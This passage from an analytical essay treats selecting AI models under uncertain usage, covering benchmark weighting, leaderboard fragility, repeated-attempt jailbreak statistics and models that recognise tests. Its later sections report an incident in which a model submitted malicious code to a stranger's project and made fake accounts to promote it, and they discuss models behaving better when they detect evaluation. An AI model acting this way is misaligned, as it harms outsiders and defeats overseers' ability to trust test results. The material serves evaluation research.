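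A distribution may also jump instead of drifting. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Online Non-Stationary Simulation Optimization Approach Based on Regime Switching*, study inputs that switch between a small number of regimes, such as rising and falling financial markets. The tester never observes the regime directly and has to infer it from the data. Their method chooses a continuous quantity, such as the size of an order, instead of picking from a list, but their way of weighting the regimes applies to both. The weight on regime l in the next period is

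Σ_k (probability that the current regime is k) × (probability of moving from k to l)

The decision-maker then chooses the option with the best weighted average, which also averages over the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. Xia and colleagues prove that the result converges to the best choice for someone who knows every regime's distribution and all the switching probabilities. Even that person doesn't know which regime comes next. They call this prediction uncertainty, and unlike ordinary input uncertainty, it persists however much data the tester collects.

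The company with three usage mixes can treat them as regimes. Suppose it has enough logs to be certain that this month's mix is P2, under which C is the best assistant. If the mix has a probability of 0.8 of staying the same next month and 0.1 of moving to each of the others, next month's expected failure rates are 4.7 per cent for C and 5.1 per cent for B, so C is still the better choice. If the probability of staying the same is only 0.6, the rates are 5.4 per cent for C and 5.2 per cent for B, so the company should pick B even though it knows the current mix exactly.

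The value of fresh logs also depends on how long the company must keep the assistant it chooses. Even when the mix stays the same with probability 0.8, B has a slightly lower expected failure rate than C two months ahead, and its advantage grows after that. A company that can switch assistants every month should pay for fresh logs, because they can change its choice each time. This month's logs are worth much less to a company that must sign a one-year contract, which may do better to buy records of how often the mix has changed.

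## Which prompts stand for deployment

Many companies have no logs of their own when they choose an AI model, so they start from public test results. Those results also depend on an evaluation distribution, which someone else chose, usually for another purpose.

### Who chose the weights

A benchmark is a fixed set of graded tasks, and its distribution is whatever its makers collected. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used a language model trained for the purpose to sort the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but only about a quarter of the prompts on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. In the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76 per cent of the questions are about science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A model that scores lower on the Korean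 test than on the English one may be worse at Korean or just worse at science.

Benchmark suites often give every task equal weight, although users request some tasks far more often than others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes weighting tasks by their share of actual use. It treats BIG-bench, a large suite that deliberately includes many rare tasks, as a test of the difficult tail rather than an estimate of typical performance.

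The publisher of a composite index sets the weights openly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its index combines nine evaluations, mostly of English text, and gives 25 per cent each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Sebastian Raschka's public gallery of model scores lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in these categories, for a total of 26.0. With 70 per cent on knowledge work and 10 per cent on each of the others, the total would be about 35. With 70 per cent on science instead, and 10 per cent on each of the others, it would be about 18.

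On a public preference leaderboard, the weights depend on who turns up. A visitor to Chatbot Arena submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

where θ is a model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 per cent in April 2023 to 44 per cent in January 2025, and Russian alone went from 1 per cent to nearly 16 per cent by December 2024. The visitors lean towards software developers, and the site rejects prompts longer than 12,000 characters.

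The models on such a leaderboard are not all tested on the same distribution either, because the site retires some of them while the prompts keep changing. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 contests among four models, with the tasks shifting gradually from one kind to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking because its score still reflected the earlier tasks.

### What people ask

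Records of real conversations are the most direct public evidence about deployment, and they differ from most tests. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, only 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages concern programming, while coding gets a quarter of the weight in Artificial Analysis' index. That weight may still be reasonable, since programmers may prefer other tools and one coding task may be worth more than many casual questions. But a company that wants an assistant for the general public should not expect the index to match what its users ask.

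Usage also changes after release. Over the period of the ChatGPT study, requests for information grew from 14 to 24 per cent of messages, and writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent. New users can account for part of such a change, but existing users also change what they ask about. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual participants and found that they asked about a wider range of topics over time, including health and mental health. Success with one kind of question may encourage people to try another, in which case deploying the assistant changes P. Logs from the first month would then underrepresent sensitive topics.

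Conversations differ in length as well as topic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports an average of 3.13 turns in tutoring conversations and 1.35 in translation ones. A test of single questions therefore covers translation fairly well but leaves out much of what happens in tutoring.

The topic shares also contain errors, because a classifier usually assigns the labels. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the classifier for a conversation's purpose agreed well with human labels. The classifier for the user's intent did worse, and only about a third of the conversations it marked as expressive were expressive. Collecting more logs does not reduce this error. A company that relies on automatic labels should check a sample by hand and use it to correct the shares.

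### How far rankings move

If every plausible mix of prompts gave the same ranking, uncertainty about the mix would not affect the choice. Researchers often measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. A τ of 0.9 means that about 5 per cent of pairs are reversed.

Near ties account for much of the instability. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, removed about half of the questions from each of five benchmarks. They dropped questions on which particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen, did unexpectedly well or badly for their general ability, while keeping the balance of topics and difficulty. They then ranked between 204 and 673 models per benchmark on the remaining questions, and the new rankings agreed closely with the old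 ones (τ between 0.90 and 0.95). The table covers only pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, and compares the reduced benchmark with random halves of the original.

| Benchmark | Near ties reversed, selected questions | Near ties reversed, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
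| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

About 50 per cent of near ties would reverse by chance, and the rate on MMLU-Pro is close to that, so a lead of less than a point there predicts almost nothing about the order on the selected questions. In four of the five benchmarks, the choice of questions has an effect well beyond that of shortening the test.

Choosing the wrong one of two models less than a point apart can still matter, because models that tie under one mix of prompts can be far apart under another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* covers 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, the median gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points on individual subjects. Of all 105 pairs, 31 changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

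The researchers also built 100 tests of 1,000 questions for each of four proportions. A model's typical rank changed by a statistically significant amount in 53 per cent of the comparisons between two proportions. With so many repetitions, even small changes can be significant, and the researchers say the overall structure of the ranking was preserved.

Changing a prompt's wording while keeping the task the same can also reorder models. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested superficial changes to prompts, such as adding quotation marks and blank lines, and found that a single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. That figure includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places. The worst changes produced rank correlations of about 0.65, roughly equivalent to the best of six models dropping to fourth place.

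Other studies suggest that wording matters less. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of each prompt. A model's score typically varied by 14 per cent of the gap between the best and worst models. The rankings still had a τ of only 0.68, so about one pair of models in six was reversed, presumably because many models had similar scores. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), better prompts changed the order on five of seven benchmarks but left the same model first overall. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports lower scores on paraphrased questions but concludes that benchmarks may still be a reasonable way to compare models.

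Realistic requests can separate models that score almost the same on a benchmark. *RealSWE* (2026) tested seven coding models on requests with the kinds of omissions that real users make. All seven solved fewer tasks. The range among the four models near the top grew from 1.7 to 3.3 points, while the gap between the strongest and weakest models shrank from 19.8 to 15.8. The realistic version would therefore be more useful for choosing among the leaders but less useful for avoiding the weakest model.

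Rankings can be less stable when the task changes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models moved by an average of six or seven places between tests of common sense and practical language tasks. The sample includes some models from 2022 and 2023 without instruction tuning, so current assistants may move less. By contrast, in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), rankings of 29 models on translated versions of MMLU agreed closely across languages, with a τ of 0.91 to 0.94. Agreement with tests written in the local language was sometimes weaker, with a τ of 0.72 for one Estonian test.

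*Gold vs. Translation* also warns against reading too much into high correlations. Strong models do well on almost everything, so two tests can rank a wide range of models similarly even if one measures little of what the other does. A company choosing among four strong assistants has already removed the differences that produce most of this agreement, so it should look at how often close competitors change places between the tests, and by how much.

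Tests rank models differently partly because some models are better prepared for a given test than others. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), researchers let every model adapt to each task before grading it, and the rankings from two mathematics tests became much more similar. Rankings after adaptation help a researcher who wants to compare underlying ability, but a company that will use a model without adapting it needs the rankings from before adaptation.

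### Two votes out of 57,477

Preference leaderboards can look precise because they collect many votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader, which is closely related to the smallest reversing shift. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. This method can miss fragile rankings, but any reversal it finds is real because the recalculation confirms it.

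On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, swapping the top two required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. MT-bench includes only six models, so wider gaps between them may explain part of the difference.

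The Arena result mainly shows that its two leaders were nearly tied. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team. Ordinary sampling error can also be large on these leaderboards. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

A leaderboard could report such doubts and let the ranking depend on the prompt. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) lets each Bradley–Terry score vary with features of the prompt, such as its length. It calculates confidence intervals for the differences between models and uses them to find the ranks each model could hold. With about 55,000 Arena votes and five models, the order changed as prompts got longer. The sets of possible ranks also widened, and for long prompts the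 data could no longer separate several of the models.

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce a separate leaderboard for any prompt. They used these leaderboards to send each prompt to the model likely to answer it best, and this router ranked first on Chatbot Arena in January 2025.

A company can avoid having to estimate the share of coding prompts, p, by routing each type of prompt to the assistant that handles it better. In the earlier example, assistant A scores 6 points higher on coding prompts and B scores 5 points higher on all others. Sending coding prompts to A and the rest to B scores 5(1 − p) points higher than using A alone and 6p points higher than using B alone. At a coding share of 50 per cent, the gains are 2.5 and 3 points, far more than the half-point difference between the two assistants. However, the company has to pay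 for both assistants and recognise coding prompts reliably.

### When the grader changes the ranking

Selection theory usually assumes that the tester can observe the performance g_i(ξ) without dispute. This is true of a simulated queue, because the computer records how long each customer waited. But whether a language model's answer is harmful or helpful is a matter of judgement, and another language model often makes that judgement.

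Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scoring method. They took five safety benchmarks, all based on AI companies' usage policies, and graded 13 open models' answers to each benchmark's prompts with all five scoring methods. The median standard deviation in a model's rate of unsafe answers was 15.5 percentage points when the scoring method changed, compared with 9.9 when the prompts changed. Scoring mattered more than prompts for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison only suggestive because their sample is small.

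The rankings exclude one scoring method because it counted almost any answer as unsafe. Under the other four, the safest model always ranked between 11th and 13th, where 13th is safest. Two models that developers had altered to stop refusing requests stayed among the four least safe, but a model adapted for finance moved across nine places. So a company choosing between two adapted models could draw its prompts from the right distribution and still pick the wrong model if its grader used a different definition of harm from the company's own.

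### What 1,000 graded prompts are worth

If a company has each assistant's average score on each topic, it can score the assistants on any mix of those topics without a new run. With four assistants and three topics, 12 averages are enough. In a simulated queue, by contrast, trying a new arrival rate usually means running the simulation again.

The price is precision. Suppose that a share p of n test prompts concern code, but the share among users is q. The company weights its coding average by q and its other average by 1 − q. If a single score has variance σ² on both kinds of prompt, the variance of the result is

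q²σ²/(np) + (1 − q)²σ²/(n(1 − p))

A test of N prompts in the right proportions would have a variance of σ²/N. The two are equal when

N = n / [q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p)]

Statisticians call N the effective sample size. If coding prompts make up 10 per cent of a 1,000-prompt test and 50 per cent of use, the bracket is 0.25/0.1 + 0.25/0.9 = 2.78, and N is 360. The 100 coding prompts carry half the weight, so most of the noise in the weighted score comes from them. By Bechhofer's formula, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a 95 per cent target, the smallest δ for two assistants is 0.74 points with 1,000 runs each and 1.23 points with an effective 360.

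The next table gives the effective size of a 1,000-prompt test for different shares of coding prompts.

| Coding share in the test | 10% in use | 50% in use | 90% in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 360 | 123 |
| 30% | 840 | 840 | 368 |
| 50% | 610 | 1,000 | 610 |

A company that doesn't know its future mix should therefore give every important topic a substantial share of the test, even if some are rare today. In the table, an equal split is always worth at least 610 prompts, whereas a test that matches a 10 per cent coding share may be worth only 123.

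With many topics or continuously varying weights, the general formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight on each prompt. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends monitoring it when reweighting logged results. A small value means that a few prompts determine the estimate.

Similar prompts reduce the effective size further. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models tend to succeed or fail together on related prompts, and that allowing for this can change rankings on major benchmarks. For prompts in groups of c with a within-group correlation of r, a standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (c − 1)r. A thousand prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 therefore have an effective size of about 270. When comparing assistants A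 and B, r should be the correlation between A's lead over B on one prompt and its lead on another in the same group. Singh and colleagues found a related problem in Arena prompts, where removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank a sample of about 197,000 conversations by a fifth.

### What reweighting cannot reach

If the test contains no coding prompts, p is zero and the formula fails because there are no coding results to reweight. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) proposes predicting scores on a new benchmark from results on old ones, assuming that the old prompts cover everything in the new benchmark. According to the paper, this assumption is hard to satisfy across different fields or languages, where the weights also vary more.

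Safety tests can cover ordinary use poorly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts in two popular collections of harmful requests with about 9,000 queries from real chatbot users. Prompts within the collections had an average textual similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.06 to the real queries. A model that passes such a test may still behave badly in ordinary conversations. The comparison does not show how closely the collections resemble real attacks.

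A subtler problem is that prompts on the same topic can differ in other ways. The company with four assistants has three usage mixes, P1, P2 and P3, which contain 20, 40 and 60 per cent coding prompts. A test set drawn half from P1 and half from P3 contains 40 per cent coding prompts, as P2 does. On that test set the failure rates are 7 per cent for A, 5.5 for B, 7.5 for C and 6 for D, so the company would pick B. Under P2, C is best, with a failure rate of 4 per cent. The coding shares are the same, so the prompts within each topic must differ in difficulty, length or some other respect.

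The company can look for such differences by collecting a small sample of new prompts, grading the answers and comparing the results on each topic with the old results. If they differ, it needs narrower topics or new tests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) provides a framework for relating several measures of shift to changes in performance, but calls robust measurement an open challenge.

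Reweighting also uses the same prompts for every mix, so under the worst-case rule it carries the risk that Li, Wan and Hong found when distributions share inputs. A company that applies the rule should therefore keep enough prompts on each topic that one lucky batch does not hide a weakness.

### Selection methods that take the benchmark as given

Researchers have started to apply ranking and selection to language models, mostly to reduce sampling error:

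- **Predicting missing results.** Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, use patterns in the results so far to predict the rest, and correct for the bias in these predictions. The goal is to find the best model on a fixed benchmark.
- **Concentrating on the leaders.** *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) covers the fixed-budget setting. After a warm-up, the tester spends more runs on the strongest models, and every model takes its questions from the same queue.
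- **Allowing for price.** *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) covers the fixed-confidence setting with pairwise votes and models that cost different amounts to run. The method assumes that one model beats every other in head-to-head votes.

*Which LLM to pick?* (2026) describes an approach that avoids borrowed prompts. The tester watches a stream of incoming prompts, chooses the most informative ones for people to annotate, and selects a model for the rest. If the stream comes from the company's own users, its distribution matches deployment as long as the users do not change.

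Hardly any work uses robust or Bayesian methods to select among AI models when the evaluation distribution is uncertain. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) maximises worst-case performance over an ambiguity set around the evaluation distribution, but it chooses among instructions for one model. A related paper, *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024), considers groups of a fixed size, such as a fifth of all cases, defined by chosen characteristics. It estimates a model's performance on the worst such group and uses the estimate to decide whether that single model is safe to deploy.

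A company could calculate the same figure for each of its four assistants and pick the best. To divide its test prompts among topics, it would still need a rule with a guarantee that accounts for reweighting and clusters. The simulation procedures don't provide one because they treat each scenario as a separate source of runs, whereas one run of an AI model on a coding prompt gives information about every mix that contains code.

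### One standard mix or many

The main argument for a single standard distribution is that buyers can compare results from different laboratories and years only if the test stays the same. A standard also prevents sellers from choosing weights that favor their own assistants. Each of the four assistants is best under some blend of P1, P2 and P3, so without a standard, four suppliers could each truthfully advertise first place.

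The first argument against a standard is that it may match no buyer's needs. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the model that led on a general mix of subjects came second on a test assembled for a legal chatbot. *OmniStepBench* (2026), which tests 42 models on 233 multi-step tasks, likewise gives different rankings for different workloads. It cautions against reading its total score as a universal ranking.

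Developers can also train a model for the kind of prompts used to rank it. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate against a fixed rival on Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. A buyer whose users resemble Arena visitors would benefit from this training, but for other buyers the higher ranking would reflect little improvement.

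Publishers have begun to offer several sets of weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in real tasks. The interface in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) lets people weight groups of Arena prompts themselves and see how the ranking changes.

Much of the conflict disappears if the standard covers the prompts and the grading but leaves the weights open. A publisher could report each model's average on every topic, the number of prompts in that topic and how often each pair of models disagreed. Buyers could then apply their own weights, fixed before they see the scores, and estimate how precise the result is. The prompts could stay secret so that developers cannot train on them. Buyers would still be unable to give weight to any kind of prompt that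 the publisher leaves out of the test.

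## Attackers, and models that recognise a test

Reweighting, like nearly every method so far, assumes that the deployment distribution exists before the company chooses an assistant and that enough data would reveal it. Attackers break this assumption because they choose their inputs to suit the system they face. Models that can recognise a test also break it, because they may answer the same prompt differently in the test and in use.

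### Attackers respond to the choice

Suppose the three columns in the company's table of failure rates stand for three kinds of attack instead of three usage mixes, and the company currently uses A. A fails most often against the third kind, 12 per cent of the time, so attackers use that kind and the company's logs contain little else. Based on those logs, the company would replace A with C, which fails against such attacks only 5 per cent of the time. Attackers would then switch to the first kind, against which C fails 10 per cent of the time. The company could not have learned this from more logs, because they record attacks on A.

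The company can instead treat each threat model as one entry in the ambiguity set. A system's failure rate under threat model j is the success rate of the best attack available to that attacker:

v_ij = max over attacks a possible under threat model j of (failure rate of system i against a)

If an attacker can use all three kinds of attack, each assistant's failure rate equals its earlier worst-case mean, but the maximum is now a forecast of what a competent attacker will do. The weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 no longer apply, because the attacker decides how often each kind occurs.

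The company still does not know which attackers will turn up. They may be novices or experts, with access to only a public chat window or to a copy of the model itself. Their computing power matters too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has shown that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing changes how difficult a task it can solve. The strength of an attacker who uses such agents therefore depends on their budget.

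### One attempt or a hundred

Changing only the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Suppose system X has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request. System Y always fails on 5 per cent of harmful requests and never on the rest. An attacker who makes n attempts at one request succeeds against X with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, but repeating a request to Y does not change the result.

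| Attempts at the same request | X fails | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |

X looks safer on the first attempt, but Y does from the third attempt on. A tester who tries each request once will see failure rates of 2 per cent for X and 5 per cent for Y, however many requests the test contains, and will pick X. The tester would have to repeat the same requests to see that the ranking changes.

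Real systems lie between these extremes, with some requests much more likely to succeed than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance of success on one attempt is α/(α + β). After a large number of attempts, N, the share of requests on which the attacker has still not succeeded is about

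[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The speed of the decline depends on α. When α is small, many requests almost never succeed, and extra attempts help the attacker little.

If one system has α = 1 and β = 49, and another has α = 0.1 and β = 1.9, their failure rates on a single attempt are again 2 and 5 per cent. The order reverses at the 13th attempt instead of the third, and after 100 attempts the rates are about 67 and 35 per cent.

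Feng and colleagues tried each request 100 times and used the results to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also compared two types of attack on one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found that the type that succeeded less often on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th. The same reversal can happen between models, because α depends on the combination of attack, model and grader.

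Predicting much further ahead is riskier. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tracked attacks on medium-sized open-weight models for around 10,000 attempts and found that success did not follow a fixed power law like the one above.

### Rankings that depend on the attacker

A persistent attacker can erase the differences between some models but not between others. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models on 100 harmful requests each, using an automated attacker that adapted throughout a conversation. Models from the Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families failed on every request, so the results gave no way to rank them. The more resistant models did better in some categories of harm than in others. MiniMax M2, for example, failed on only 10 per cent of requests about violence. Model size did not predict resistance.

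The attacker's budget also mattered here. Against the resistant models, the attacker used between 13,000 and 24,000 queries for the 100 requests, an average of 130 to 240 per request. A limit of 100 queries per request would have ended the average search before it was complete.

The ranking can also depend on where the threat comes from. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. But Mythos 5 came last of eight models when AISI tested whether an agent would attack outsiders on its own initiative. A company could reasonably rank this model first or last, depending on whether it is worried about hijacking or about agents exceeding their instructions.

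### Should the company plan for the strongest attacker?

Worst-case selection is easier to justify against attackers than against changing usage mixes, because attackers seek out the worst case and because past attacks are a poor basis for weights. Past attacks show what worked against earlier systems, so they tend to understate the attacks that will work against the new one. A rare threat also becomes common once an expert publishes the attack and novices copy it.

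Many weak attackers can also be as dangerous as one strong attacker. If a hundred people each try the same request once against X, they succeed as often in total as one person who tries it a hundred times. If a single success does the damage, perhaps because the attacker can publish the answer, the company should plan for the total number of attempts.

The argument is weaker when each success harms only one person. Suppose 1 attacker in 100 would repeat a request 100 times and the others would try once. On average, attackers then succeed 2.8 per cent of the time against X and 5 per cent against Y. X has the better average until persistent attackers make up about 3.5 per cent of attackers, but the worst-case rule selects Y however rare persistent attackers are. Because attackers choose their attacks, the company can take the worst case within each threat model. It can still use weights across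 threat models, because nobody chooses which attackers exist.

An implausible threat model can also dominate the decision, as the garbled prompts did earlier. Suppose someone adds an attacker who tries 100 different requests once each and needs only one to succeed.

| Threat model | X fails | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 5% |
| 100 attempts at one request | 87% | 5% |
| One attempt at each of 100 requests | 87% | 99% |

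With only the first two rows, the worst-case rule selects Y. Adding the third row changes the choice to X. That choice is sensible if the company fears people who want any embarrassing answer to post online, but not if every likely attacker wants one particular piece of information. Minimax regret still selects Y, which is at most 13 points worse than X, while X can be 82 points worse than Y. A stronger attacker, who can retrain a stolen copy of either model until it stops refusing, would succeed every time, so the worst-case scores would be equal and could not guide the choice.

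The company can limit this problem by requiring evidence, for each entry, of who the attacker is, what the attack costs and what the attacker would gain. It can also remove some threats itself. If it blocks users after five attempts at a harmful request, X's failure rate against one user falls from 87 to about 10 per cent, provided the user cannot open new accounts.

Threats missing from the list are harder to deal with. Apart from sampling error, the worst result among the attacks tried cannot be worse than the worst among all possible attacks, so the test tends to make every system look safer than it is. How much safer depends on how hard the testers searched. If they spend a month attacking X and a day attacking Y, Y may look safer only because they have not found its weaknesses. A fair comparison needs equal effort against every system, including time to adapt the attacks to each one.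 As with benchmark prompts, testers should keep some attacks secret.

### A condition missing from the sample

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Let r be the share of test runs in which it does so. Its failure rate in the test is

r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose one assistant fails on 1 per cent of prompts when it recognises a test and on 10 per cent otherwise, while another fails on 4 per cent in both conditions. If both recognise every test, the first looks better in testing, with a failure rate of 1 per cent against 4 per cent. If both also mistake 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, the first fails on 9.55 per cent of prompts in use, while the second still fails on 4 per cent.

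Importance weighting cannot correct this error when r is 1, because no run shows how the assistant behaves when it does not recognise a test. Matching the topics and difficulty of real prompts does not help either if the assistant still recognises every prompt as part of a test. Weighting can correct the share of coding prompts because the test contains some of them.

If the assistants recognise 99 per cent of runs as tests, the correction is possible but nearly useless, because by the earlier formula a test of 1,000 prompts has an effective size of about 11. The tester would also need to know which runs those are, and a model does not always say when it suspects a test. Anthropic noted this in its assessment of Mythos 5 and described such awareness as significant.

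The error remains even if every assistant gets the same prompts, because the tester may be comparing one assistant's test behaviour with another's ordinary behaviour.

### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which from real use. The chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76 to 89 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signals inside six models that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts and scored at least 70 per cent on the same measure.

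A model can recognise tests almost perfectly when they look like tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own runs on six groups of standard tests. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

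A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 27 per cent of its runs, although it classified nearly all of them as tests when asked. It never mentioned being tested for alignment in the tests of ability.

More realistic tests can help, but perhaps not for long. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up whose runs models could not reliably distinguish from real use. In later work covering Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell test runs from real use when asked.

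Recognising a test matters for a ranking only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted as if it were in use. That experiment shows that a model can behave differently in tests, but not that this is common in models without such training. One outside evaluator nevertheless declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

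### Fewer attacks, but more suspicion

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when AISI was testing AI models on hacking challenges with internet access switched on. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval.

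*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) announced an inquiry into why this happened. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had to solve a hacking challenge with a specified target after earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave when it stopped before doing so.

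| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

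GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 tie at zero, but the stated reasons suggest that they might not tie in scenarios where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 may also look better than it should, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

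If test recognition alone explains why Mythos 5.1 attacked in only 0.3 per cent of runs, the model must have recognised 99.5 per cent of them as tests. This assumes that it never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in 60 per cent of runs. Recognising 99.5 per cent is possible, since GPT-5.2 did so on standard tests when asked. If Mythos 5.1 recognised a smaller share, something else would also have improved.

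A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, this would rule out an attack rate above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the model recognised 270 of the runs as tests, the other 30 would rule out only rates above about 10 per cent.

Other tests give different figures. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, down from roughly 80 per cent for an earlier Mythos model. Both tests show an improvement, but a buyer who saw only AISI's 0.3 per cent would think the problem had almost gone.

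Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better, but one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely because nobody would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate could overstate how often it would attack real people.

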